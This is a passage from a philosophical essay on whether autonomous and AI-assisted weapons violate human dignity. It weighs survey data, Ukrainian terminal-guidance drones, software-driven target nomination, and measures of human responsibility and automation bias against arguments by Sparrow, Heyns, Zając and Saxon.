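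Kahn admits he states the ranking "rather dogmatically", and Rosert and Sauer would reject it. They introduced dignity so that a better record of sparing civilians could not outweigh it. Someone who thinks Kahn's officer should send the machines will find their position too rigid, regardless of how the machines use data.

The choice may be less stark for an air strike, because a human can use accurate software for advice and still make each decision, as Asaro proposes. This arrangement can satisfy someone who objects only to letting an algorithm decide, but not someone who thinks that turning a person into data already violates his dignity, however accurate the software is and however careful the humans are.

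### Public revulsion, and a survey in nine countries

Rosert and Sauer expect an appeal to dignity to work because the public's reaction to autonomous weapons is "mostly visceral". They cite polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons in 2013 and 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in 2018. They also quote Sharkey, who doubts the dignity argument but grants that the word evokes a strong visceral response. Revulsion may help a campaign, but it does not show that the campaign's argument is sound. Sharkey reports Birnbacher's complaint that people use "human dignity" to express an emotional reaction without meaning anything more specific.

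A recent survey gives a better idea of what people react to. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos conducted the survey online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each group ranged from advice to full automation. Respondents also gave their views on AI, military force and machines that decide about life and death in separate questions.

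Average answers from five of the countries show the pattern.

| Statement | UK | Germany | US | Spain | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.22 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests options for attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.12 | 5.28 |
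| An AI-controlled defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.87 | 5.06 |
| Machines should never decide about life and death without human control (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.05 | 6.09 | 5.71 |

In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous lethal system least. In the five countries shown, ratings were at most 0.41 points lower for software that looks for air strike targets than for software for supply routes. They were a further 0.32 to 0.78 points lower for a system that kills without human intervention, and in each country this second drop was larger than the first. People seem to mind the lack of human intervention more than the use of software to look for targets.

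Even so, only the British average for the autonomous system fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Many respondents evidently agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet gave a fairly mild rating to a machine that does. The wording may explain part of this, because the item describes a defence system that attacks "enemy units". Some people also declined to judge; in Britain, 934 respondents answered the question of principle, but only 767 rated the autonomous system.

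Jungherr and colleagues then tested which attitudes were associated with support for military AI. Across the six uses, belief in the benefits of AI was by far the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63, while the coefficient for opposition in principle to lethal autonomy was close to zero (−0.02). In an unplanned analysis of the fully autonomous lethal system alone, opposition in principle was a stronger predictor (−0.17), but still much weaker than belief in the benefits of AI (0.74).

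These results are partly encouraging for Rosert and Sauer, since unease is concentrated on the weapons they want to ban. They are less encouraging for a campaign against digital dehumanisation in general. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that political actors would have to connect the unease about autonomous killing to other military uses of AI, because most people do not do so themselves.

But the survey does not directly test the claim about data. Its item on air strikes mentions "potential targets", which a respondent might picture as bridges or radar stations, and none of the six uses involves scoring people or putting their names on a list. Someone who accepts software that finds a bridge might still be appalled by software that rates everyone in a city on how much they resemble a militant.

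## When a human chooses the person and a machine kills

The people surveyed in nine countries were least comfortable with a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Such a system both finds its targets and attacks them, so the answers do not show which of these two functions people disliked. With some weapons, a human chooses the target and software carries out only the attack. If the dignity objection is about who kills, it should apply to these weapons just as it does to fully autonomous ones.

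### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the link before the drone arrives. Terminal guidance software steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a human has already chosen. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes how this "target lock" works.

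1. The pilot finds a target in the video and decides to attack it.
2. He marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software.
3. The software tracks the marked target and corrects the drone's course as the target moves.
4. If the video or the command link fails, the drone carries on towards the target.

The software also helps when a drone loses its connection without being jammed. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that it was "simply wonderful" to let the drone do the rest of the work.

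Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that AI-guided drone strikes increased tenfold in 2026. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The increase shows how fast the practice is spreading, but not how many strikes there were or how many of them hit. The hit rate has little bearing on the dignity objection, though it matters a great deal to soldiers and bystanders.

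Suppose a drone pilot recognises the mortar commander crossing the farmyard and locks on to him from 500 metres. The link fails immediately afterwards. At 90 kilometres an hour the drone needs another 20 seconds to reach him, with only software steering it. If a machine must not carry out the killing, this strike violates the commander's dignity, even though a human singled him out moments earlier.

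A howitzer shell fired from 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, and nobody steers it either. The drone's software keeps making corrections while a shell merely falls, and a critic could object to that difference. But every correction steers the drone toward the person the pilot chose. If the commander runs for the barn, the drone follows him, whereas a shell aimed at the yard may miss him and kill the plumber next door. The software makes it more likely that the person killed is the one a human chose.

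A person does not always choose the specific target. Wood and colleagues distinguish two uses of what the industry calls "last mile" autonomy. In the first, autonomy is a fail-safe in case the communication link is lost, and they say that weapons with only this feature are often not properly autonomous. In the second, the weapon makes the final selection itself within limits that people have set, as some anti-ship missiles do when they pick one vessel out of a group.

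Ukrainian practice includes target selection by both humans and machines. According to Zhluktenko, all the systems in the field still largely keep a human in the loop. But Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone who is delighted that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot may not even have seen it. A pilot who accepts the box is approving the AI's suggestion more than choosing a target. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone only as far as the target area, where the drone finds and identifies the target by itself. Ukraine also says that when some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal, they continued along planned routes and their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets.

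These cases raise the question of machine selection again. To test whether it matters in itself that a machine does the killing, the pilot, not the machine, must have found and marked the man.

### A weapon that looks for one face

Heyns discusses a weapon that uses facial recognition to find a particular person. In his view, the programmer who identified that person as a target has already distinguished lawful targets from unlawful ones, so the machine does not do so. He adds that such a weapon may not be fully autonomous, depending partly on how soon after its release it attacks.

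Heyns also gives the example of a senior commander in a building with some civilians and the computers that hold his organisation's plans. Depending on the commander's importance and the number of civilians, the law of war may allow an air force to flatten the building. A weapon that could go inside, identify the commander and attack only him would spare the civilians and the computers. Heyns thinks humans could have meaningful control over this weapon, because a human identified the target, the space is confined, and the attack comes soon after release.

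Heyns does not say that it violates the commander's dignity when, as here, a human chooses and a machine kills. He is concerned about abuse, and would consider giving up the weapon altogether if armies were likely to use it where human control is weaker. He would do the same with an anti-personnel mine that somebody could use lawfully in one special case. The risk of abuse is a reason to ban a weapon, but it does not mean that the man in the building suffers an indignity.

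Facial recognition also matches a pattern, but a match only confirms that this is the man the analyst chose. The score of 83 measured how closely the mortar commander resembled known fighters. The complaint that an army kills people for matching a pattern is therefore weak against the face-matching weapon, as long as the analyst had good reason to choose the target. The weapon might kill the commander's brother by mistake, but a sniper could make the same mistake.

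Heyns's condition about time matters because a machine can do the same thing on a recent human decision or on a much older one. If the army releases the weapon tonight, the weapon acts on a recent decision. If the army sends it to hunt the commander for a year, it may find him in a hospital bed, or long after he has stopped fighting, and the analyst never considered whether to kill him in those circumstances.

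### Landmines

A landmine can kill decades after a soldier lays it, and the soldier chooses a path rather than a particular person. Sparrow observes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the identity of a mine's victim is indeterminate, not merely unknown. When a soldier buries a mine, nothing yet settles whom it will kill, whereas an officer who fires a missile at a barracks is firing at particular people, even if she could not name them.

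A mine does not judge its victim. Its pressure plate closes a circuit under a boot, whether a mortar commander or a plumber is wearing it. One can call a certain weight the mine's target profile, but responding to that weight hardly amounts to picking someone out. A critic who objects only to machines making judgements about people would therefore have no complaint against mines, which are among the crudest weapons in use. An objection that covers mines has to be either that no human chose the victim or that a mechanism carried out the killing.

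A soldier could use the same mine in three ways. She could bury it and leave. She could stay, watch the path through binoculars, and press a button when the mortar commander reaches the spot. Or she could keep the mine switched off until she sees him coming alone, then switch it on and let his step set it off.

If she switches the mine on for him, it kills him exactly as it would have if she had buried it and left. Morally, though, this is much closer to pressing the button, because she has chosen this man and made sure that the mine will kill nobody else. Someone who accepts the button but condemns the switch must think it matters a great deal whether her thumb or his boot closed the circuit. So an ordinary mine seems to be wrong, as far as dignity is concerned, because nobody chose the victim.

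### Killing as a relation between persons

There is a serious argument that the manner of killing matters as well. In his 1972 essay *War and Massacre*, which Sparrow quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel says that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". The act should express an attitude towards him and not just towards the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Nagel applies this requirement to killing in war. An infantryman can shoot an enemy who is shooting at him and still meet it, because his hostility responds to that man and what he is doing.

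Sparrow takes this to mean that people who kill must keep an "interpersonal" relationship with those they kill. They do so by acknowledging the facts about a person that make him a legitimate target, and by accepting that he might instead have had a right to be left alone. The relationship appears to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, since in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

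This objection is still about the decision, and the pilot who locked on to the mortar commander did decide. Sparrow himself also notes that the relationship is missing only if we regard the robot as the killer. We could equally regard it as a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people she means to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates is unlikely to know who is there. If she can still respect the people she kills, perhaps an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can too. Sparrow adds that the comparison may count against the cruise missile, because many people are uneasy about anonymous killing at long range.

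He also suggests that a machine with enough agency might interrupt the "transmission" of the officer's intention. This could apply to a weapon that selects its own targets, but it is hard to see how it applies to software that follows a man across a farmyard after the officer has chosen him. The locked drone also falls outside Sparrow's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can choose which targets to attack and whose choices remain somewhat uncertain even when it works perfectly.

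Sparrow's other argument might still apply to this case. He holds that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity, and what counts as mutilation depends on what people generally understand by it. Sparrow believes that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as profoundly disrespectful, and that this shared understanding helps make it so.

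Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a missile causes the same death whether a robot or a pilot fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's means of killing, we have to judge the robot as well as the missile it carries. A means of killing can be disrespectful even if the person using it chose her target carefully. His argument is an objection to killing by machine because it does not depend on any fault in how the target was chosen.

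Sparrow's argument does depend on public opinion, however, and he concedes that this makes it much weaker than critics might prefer. The nine-country survey found only mild unease about full autonomy, and it did not cover drones that complete an attack their pilot began. If terminal guidance becomes as ordinary as the guided missile, people may stop seeing contempt in it, and on Sparrow's view it would then no longer be disrespectful.

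Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, a critical review of the dignity arguments, rejects the idea that attackers must have a relationship with their targets. He agrees that a machine has no such relationship with its target, but he says the same of almost every other form of modern combat. He does not see why people defending themselves should have to form a relationship with an aggressor before repelling him. He also denies that autonomous weapons turn enemy soldiers into objects. In combat, he says, people attack their enemies as threats, and a machine that follows the law of war need not treat them as threats any more than human troops do.

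Zając argues that combatants have a right to be treated as the law of war requires, but no right to particular thoughts or feelings in the person who kills them. Most soldiers have never had such thoughts, and nobody could check whether they had. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a killer feel the seriousness of a death. It is a weaker reply to anyone who demands a human decision, because the drone pilot could meet that demand without feeling anything, and an army can record who decided and what that person knew.

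### Mercy, hope and Franz Stigler

Heyns gives another reason to care about what happens after a human chooses the target. When a machine attacks people, they have no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the humanity of the enemy. He admits that people under attack in modern warfare seldom have a real chance to do so, but he says that hope has never been completely ruled out until now. He thinks people need such hope, and that a world where machines have power over life and death would be bleaker for anyone who knows they could become a target.

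This kind of hope is a weak basis for objecting to the strike on the farmhouse. The commander never learns what is coming, and soldiers under artillery fire have long known that they cannot plead with a shell. Heyns's point about restraint is stronger. A human, unlike a machine, can think "It's lawful, but it's awful" and hold back from attacking a lawful target.

His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came across a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, a high military decoration. Instead, he escorted it to safety so that other German aircraft would not fire on it.

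The bomber was a lawful target throughout. Stigler spared it after he had found it and could easily have destroyed it. If he had instead seen it as a dot on a radar screen and locked a long-range missile on to it, a human would have chosen the target and a machine would have carried out the attack, but Stigler would not have come close enough to want to spare it. A human choice of target therefore does not guarantee everything Heyns values, because a reason for mercy may appear between the choice and the death.

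However, people can also lose this opportunity when they use weapons that aren't autonomous. A gunner cannot call back a shell when somebody raises a white flag. A cruise missile that nobody can redirect takes 75 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour, and the people at the target may change a great deal in that time. If killing someone without being able to relent violates their dignity, armies were violating dignity long before anyone built an autonomous weapon.

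Zając regards mercy as the only dignity argument that does not reduce to another kind of objection, but he thinks it is far too weak to justify a ban. He gives the example of Ulysses S. Grant, the Union general in the American Civil War, who saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge as they evacuated Richmond. Grant did not bring up his artillery, explaining that he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated men and hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week his soldiers had to fight them again, in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and he worried that they would get away and become guerrillas.

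Grant at least knew the strategic situation and had the authority to put his men at risk. A private who spares an enemy knows much less, and his comrades may suffer for it. Zając concludes that if the war is just, acts of mercy by ordinary soldiers probably do more harm than good on average. This reasoning is limited because soldiers on both sides usually believe their own war is just. Zając makes an exception for wars such as the First World War, in which neither side was in the right and sparing an unprepared enemy could lead to an unofficial local truce.

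Zając also takes the problem of child soldiers seriously. The writer Paul Scharre once served in a small unit that was watching a village when the Taliban used a six-year-old as a spotter. The soldiers never treated killing the child as an option, although sparing the child put their mission at risk and exposed them to attack by a much larger force. Zając replies that armies could give their machines stricter rules in places where they expect children, and that human soldiers nearby should be able to take a weapon out of autonomous mode. This would give those soldiers a chance to prevent a killing even when they would not have to carry it out themselves.

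Grant's case supports the same idea. He could be merciful even though his weapon was artillery, which can't be, because he knew who was on the bridge before his guns were in position. Scharre's unit and Stigler also learned what they needed to know while they could still hold their fire. None of them needed to be guiding a weapon at the moment of impact.

### When outsiders cannot tell who was flying

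Deane-Peter Baker, writing in The Strategy Bridge, expects armies to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or under remote human control. When such a weapon kills someone, often only the person who set its mode will know whether it was operating autonomously. Other observers could say only that the victim's dignity may have been violated.

Baker does not claim this refutes the objection, since a peeping Tom who is never caught still violates his victim's privacy. But he thinks an invisible violation is an awkward basis for regulating something as crude as war, because the law and ethics of war focus almost exclusively on reducing physical harm. The rule against mutilating corpses is an exception, as it protects people who can no longer suffer.

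An objection to careless human decisions has the same problem. A bomb crater looks the same whether an officer studied the file for an hour or listened to a voice for 20 seconds. In both cases the evidence is in the army's records, which outsiders may never see. This makes any rule about human control hard to enforce, but it does not help us decide which kind of control dignity requires.

With terminal guidance, the target's own side may determine whether a human or a machine carries out the killing. Suppose a commander's comrades are jamming the drone that is flying towards him. If the jamming cuts the link, software completes the attack; otherwise the pilot does. On the view that a machine must not carry out the killing, the commander suffers an indignity only if his comrades' attempt to save him succeeds in cutting the link, which is hard to believe.

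A critic could say that the pilot acted wrongly earlier, when he launched a drone that would continue without him if the link failed. But then he acted just as wrongly if the link never failed and he flew the drone all the way himself. The wrong would be his willingness to give up the power to stop the attack, not the machine's completing it.

### A human's last chance to decide again

When software flies a drone on the last stretch to its target, a pilot watching over a working link can still call off the attack, even when the drone is close. A gunner who aims and fires a howitzer by hand has no such chance once he has fired, though software does much less in his attack. Everything Heyns says about mercy and restraint counts in favour of the drone, whereas the view that a machine must not carry out the killing favours the howitzer.

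The time during which nobody can stop an attack varies enormously between weapons. The figures below use the speeds and distances already assumed.

| Weapon | What a human chose | How long nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked drone with a working link | The man | Almost no time |
| Locked drone that loses its link at 500 metres | The man | 20 seconds |
| Howitzer shell fired from 20 kilometres | The place | About a minute |
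| Cruise missile that nobody can redirect, fired from 1,000 kilometres | The place | 75 minutes |
| Face-matching weapon without a link | The man | Minutes to months |
| Landmine that a soldier buries and leaves | The path | Up to decades |

In 20 seconds the commander might drop his rifle, or a child might run out to meet him. Either would matter, but both are unlikely, and the pilot's reasons for attacking almost certainly still hold when the drone arrives. Over several months those reasons may disappear, and then no human has judged that this man, as he now is, should die. A long enough delay therefore turns a human decision into the kind of advance decision that Heyns rejects, which explains why he thinks the face-matching weapon could be acceptable only if it attacks promptly.

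A short gap between a human's decision and the kill is hard to describe as an affront to dignity without condemning nearly all artillery. The reason for the gap may still matter. Ukrainian pilots lose their links because of jamming and steep dives, and without terminal guidance many of their attacks would fail. UNIAN mentions that autonomy also reduces the number of decisions each operator has to make and might let one person run many drones at once. Suppose an army has a working link but tells its pilots to look away as soon as they have locked on, so that they can start the next attack. It has given up the chance to notice a child in the yard to save a few seconds of a pilot's time. The victim's side can fairly complain about this, but their complaint is against the people who arranged the work this way.

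A last chance to hold fire is also of little use to someone who knows little about the target. Stigler could see the aircraft he spared, but the pilot who bombs the farmhouse may have only a location and a time.

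## When a human's approval counts as a decision

A pilot who bombs the farmhouse knowing only the location and time relies on someone else having decided that the mortar commander should die. If software nominated the commander as a target, that someone is the officer who approved the nomination. Heyns and Asaro can both accept the strike if she made a real decision, but not if she merely signed, so they need a way to tell whether she really decided.

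There are three plausible tests of whether an officer's approval counts as a decision: whether she could have refused, whether her judgement would have stopped the strike if the facts had been different, and whether she considered reasons for and against killing this particular man. She can pass one and fail the others.

### The power to refuse

An officer passes the refusal test if she has the authority to reject a nomination and the strike cannot go ahead without her. She fails it, at least for confirmed fighters, if she has orders to approve them all. Douer and Meyer (2018) observe in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that governments answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. Without further detail, that promise guarantees little more than the power to refuse.

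Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, also describe an existing formula that makes this test more exact. It scores a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the fewest changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, needed to make her action decisive. If the strike needs only this officer's approval, her action is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and she scores 1. Suppose three officers vote, a majority is enough, and all three approve. No single refusal would have stopped the strike, but any officer's vote would have been decisive if one colleague had voted the other way, so *N* is 1 and each officer scores ½.

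The formula gives the same score of 1 to an officer who reads the file all night and to one who approves it unread. In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) repeat a well-known example of an operator alone in a room who authorises a shot by pressing a button whenever a light goes on. He could choose not to press it, but the light is his only information, so he has no reason to refuse one shot and allow another. An officer needs the power to refuse, since otherwise her opinion of the case makes no difference, but she can have that power without deciding anything about the man on her screen.

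### A different answer for a different man

Suppose an army lowers its threshold and the plumber's file reaches the officer. If she rejects him because he only repairs pumps, then her approval of the mortar commander depended on what the commander actually does. Under this difference test, an approval counts as a decision if the person giving it would have refused had the relevant facts been different. The operator who watches the light fails the test because he would have approved anyway.

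The test has to specify which facts are relevant. An officer who spends 20 seconds listening for a male voice, as one of +972's sources described, would refuse to approve the strike if she heard a woman. Her answer therefore depends on the target's sex, which has almost nothing to do with whether he is a fighter. She passes the test only if her answer also depends on facts such as whether he still fights and who is in the house with him.

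In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports that officers using Lavender had only seconds for each check were probably wrong. (Lauren Kahn is a researcher at Georgetown University, not the philosopher who challenged critics to name a property unique to autonomous weapons.) Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that its commanders accepted. If so, the commanders' choice of that level matters more than the speed of the checks. But a commander would set the same level whether or not the plumber was on the list, so his choice fails the difference test for any particular person.

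An army could check whether its officers' approvals count as decisions by mixing invented files of obvious civilians in with the real target nominations and counting how many each officer rejects. This partly answers Zając's complaint that nobody can verify what a killer was thinking, because the check relies on what officers do.

However, an officer can pass the test without exercising much judgement. Her superiors might give her a checklist that tells her to reject anyone who is under 18, is in hospital or has left the armed group. If she applies it correctly, her answers vary with relevant facts. But a second program could apply the same checklist, and then no human would have judged the case.

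### Reasons about this person

In his 2019 Strategy Bridge essay, *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who works on military ethics at the Army War College, compares the decision to kill with a judge's decision. A checklist, like a formula, fixes beforehand what is relevant, whereas a human judge can ask whether she would have done the same in the defendant's place, and can discover during the trial that something nobody had thought of matters.

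In a note, Pfaff says that the person who decides to harm someone should understand that she is harming another person and should consider "reasons not to do it". This reasons test is close to what Heyns demands. Pfaff adds that a machine may learn to recognise many relevant factors but would still consider only reasons to harm. That overstates the limits of software, which can lower a man's score because he teaches at a school every morning.

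But the school is only evidence that the man isn't a fighter, and gives no reason to spare him if he is one. The score doesn't reflect whether the mortar commander means to surrender or whether his group would replace him within days. A nomination therefore presents only the case for killing, and the officer has to look for any reasons against it herself.

She can do so and still not decide, if her orders require her to approve regardless of what she concludes. The best account therefore combines the tests: the officer decides if she considers reasons for and against killing this man, and would refuse if the reasons against were strong enough. Nobody can directly observe whether she considers these reasons, but the invented files would provide some evidence.

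### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a human contributes to an outcome when a machine advises her. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral and legal responsibility. It is roughly the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's output.

Let *Y* be the software's output for a file (flagged or not flagged) and *X* the officer's action (approve or reject). Her responsibility is then

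*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible actions, where *p* is the probability of each action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average entropy of *X* that remains once the software's output, *Y*, is known. The ratio is 0 if the output determines the officer's action and 1 if her action is independent of it.

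Suppose the software flags 500 of 1,000 files. The officer rejects 50 of the flagged files and approves none of the unflagged ones.

1. She approves 450 files, so a file picked at random has a 45 per cent chance of approval. The entropy is −(0.45 × log₂ 0.45 + 0.55 × log₂ 0.55), or about 0.993 bits.
2. If the software did not flag the file, she certainly rejects it, and the entropy is 0. If the software flagged it, the chances are 90 per cent for approval and 10 per cent for rejection, which gives an entropy of about 0.469 bits.
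3. Half the files are of each kind, so the average remaining entropy is half of 0.469, or about 0.234 bits.
4. Her responsibility is 0.234 / 0.993, or about 0.24.

If she approved every flagged file, no uncertainty would remain in either half and she would score 0.

The score depends heavily on which people one counts. If officers had rejected one in ten of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, their score across Gaza's whole population of 2.3 million would have been about 0.07, because the software had already excluded nearly everyone. The score would have been 1 if one counted only the files that reached the officers, because the software's output was the same for all of them and could not explain which ones the officers rejected.

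Both figures are correct. The 0.07 reflects how little the officers contributed to picking these people out of the population, while the 1 reflects that only the officers separated the approved nominees from the rejected ones. Someone who objects to machine selection will care about the 0.07, but an army that wants to show that humans are in charge could truthfully publish the 1.

### Random refusals and honest agreement

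An officer could also score 0.24 by rolling a ten-sided die for each flagged file and rejecting the man whenever it shows a 1. She would score about 0.62 if she tossed a coin for each flagged file, and 1, the maximum, if she ignored the software and tossed a coin for all 1,000 files. Douer and Meyer's model attributes to the human any variation the software does not explain, whether it comes from judgement or whim.

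The score can also be too low. Suppose the software is very accurate, and an officer studies every file and finds that each flagged man is a fighter worth attacking. She rejects nobody and scores 0, the same as a colleague who approves the same files without reading them.

| What the officer does with 500 flagged files | Could she refuse? | Would she refuse if the facts were different? | Does she consider reasons about the man? | Score |
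|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each file and rejects 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| Studies each file and finds no reason to reject any | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Rejects the 50 that fail a checklist | Yes | Only for facts on the checklist | No | 0.24 |
| Rejects about 50 by rolling a die | Yes | No | No | 0.24 |
| Approves every file unread | Yes | No | No | 0 |

The measure is also an average. Douer and Meyer say it does not assess anyone's responsibility for a single past event, but the dignity objection concerns single events. A headquarters might score 0.24 over a year even though nobody opened the mortar commander's file. The score is more useful as a warning. If an officer has rejected none of the last 1,000 nominations she reviewed, either the software is very accurate or she is not deciding, and testing her with invented files would help to show which.

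Douer and Meyer tested the model on sixty students at Tel Aviv University and found that a higher score is not always better. The students played factory quality inspectors, who had to judge whether each item was defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had classed the item as defective. The better of two systems was right 87 per cent of the time.

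Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart. If these students had made the best use of the better system, they would have scored 0.12. They scored 0.46 because they trusted themselves too much, and they did worse than if they had simply obeyed the light. A second experiment with 30 students gave nearly the same result, 0.43.

Nobody died in this factory, but such overrides can cause deaths in a war. One remedy is to give the officer useful information that the software lacks. The students whose rectangles were easier to tell apart had good information of their own, so they would ideally have scored 0.47 with the same system. A patrol's report that the software never received might help an officer in the same way.

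The students also judged their own contributions fairly accurately. This makes it more credible that, as one officer told +972, he added nothing except a stamp of approval, although he was describing work in a war rather than a laboratory.

### What people do when the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An officer with strong enough automation bias fails the difference test even if she has the power to refuse, plenty of time and good intentions.

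Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied this bias in two experiments. Participants performed a visual task that simulated telling enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, and a robot advised them. Whether the robot was physically present or appeared on a screen made no difference. Participants trusted the most human-like version of the robot modestly more than the least human-like one.

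Every version of the robot disagreed with participants at random, so its disagreement contained no information about who was a combatant. Participants still reversed their identifications in response, relabelling civilians as targets or targets as civilians. A participant who believed the robot was competent had some excuse for deferring to it, but so does an officer whose superiors have told her that the software is 90 per cent accurate.

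Kahn and colleagues obtained less alarming results from future army officers. They reused an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run with 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published in 2024. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants learned whether the adviser's testing and training were complete or still under way.

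In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
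| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row matters most for the difference test because it covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong. Even the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, although they could have checked the aircraft's shape against a guide. The public did worse, but they had done barely better than guessing during practice, so they had less reason to trust themselves. The gap between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues accounted for practice scores.

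The 45 per cent figure may overstate how much good advice the two groups rejected. Kahn and colleagues call this rejection algorithm aversion, but they count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they included those in which the participant and the AI had agreed from the start, so many of the people counted as rejecting good advice may have had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

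People sometimes reject a machine's correct output, with terrible results. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Overrides like theirs would raise the human share on Douer and Meyer's measure. The decision to fire was clearly the crew's, so having a human decide does not guarantee a good outcome.

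The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly completed its testing (8.5 per cent) as when it had not (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This seems sensible, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain it. It also makes officers' independence depend on honest information about how well the software works. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, because they stop checking.

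Unlike officers approving nominations, the cadets in the experiment were identifying aircraft, not people, and had no superiors shouting for more targets. They also committed to an answer before they heard the AI's. An officer who receives a nomination learns the software's answer first, which may affect how she reads the whole file. An army could copy this order by mixing flagged and unflagged files and hiding the scores until she has made her own decision, though she would then have many more files to read.

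*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decision-making in the military, compared advice from an AI with advice from a human. Participants who received the AI's advice often denied that it had any moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice".

This scepticism offers less protection than it might seem to, because a nomination reaches the officer as intelligence rather than moral advice. It gives the mortar commander a score of 83 for his resemblance to known fighters, and this participant would have trusted the machine for that kind of claim. If the officer's orders are to attack all fighters, accepting the score also settles the moral question of whether to kill him.

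### Saxon: speed is the threat

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) rejects the idea that a machine violates the dignity of the person it kills. He points out that soldiers have never had to give their enemies a reason for killing them. In his view, dignity depends on "how we are treated and why, not who or what is treating us". He also cites international courts that treat killing and attacks on dignity as separate wrongs.

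The court rulings prove less than Saxon suggests. Several concern specific prohibitions, such as the war crime of "outrages upon personal dignity", which mostly covers the humiliation of prisoners and the abuse of corpses. A killing can fall outside that crime and still deny a person's worth. Saxon himself notes that German constitutional law treats a state's violation of the right to life as an offence against dignity.

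Saxon thinks that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the living. People need to reason about important matters to develop their judgement and remain responsible for what they do, and few matters are as important as killing. Saxon's greatest concern is the speed of these weapons "and not their autonomy per se". Machines that communicate and attack within microseconds leave nobody time to notice bad reasoning and stop it. People can study the records afterwards, but by then the chance to think has gone. He therefore wants designers to make human and machine depend on each other, which would slow the weapon down enough for people to use their judgement.

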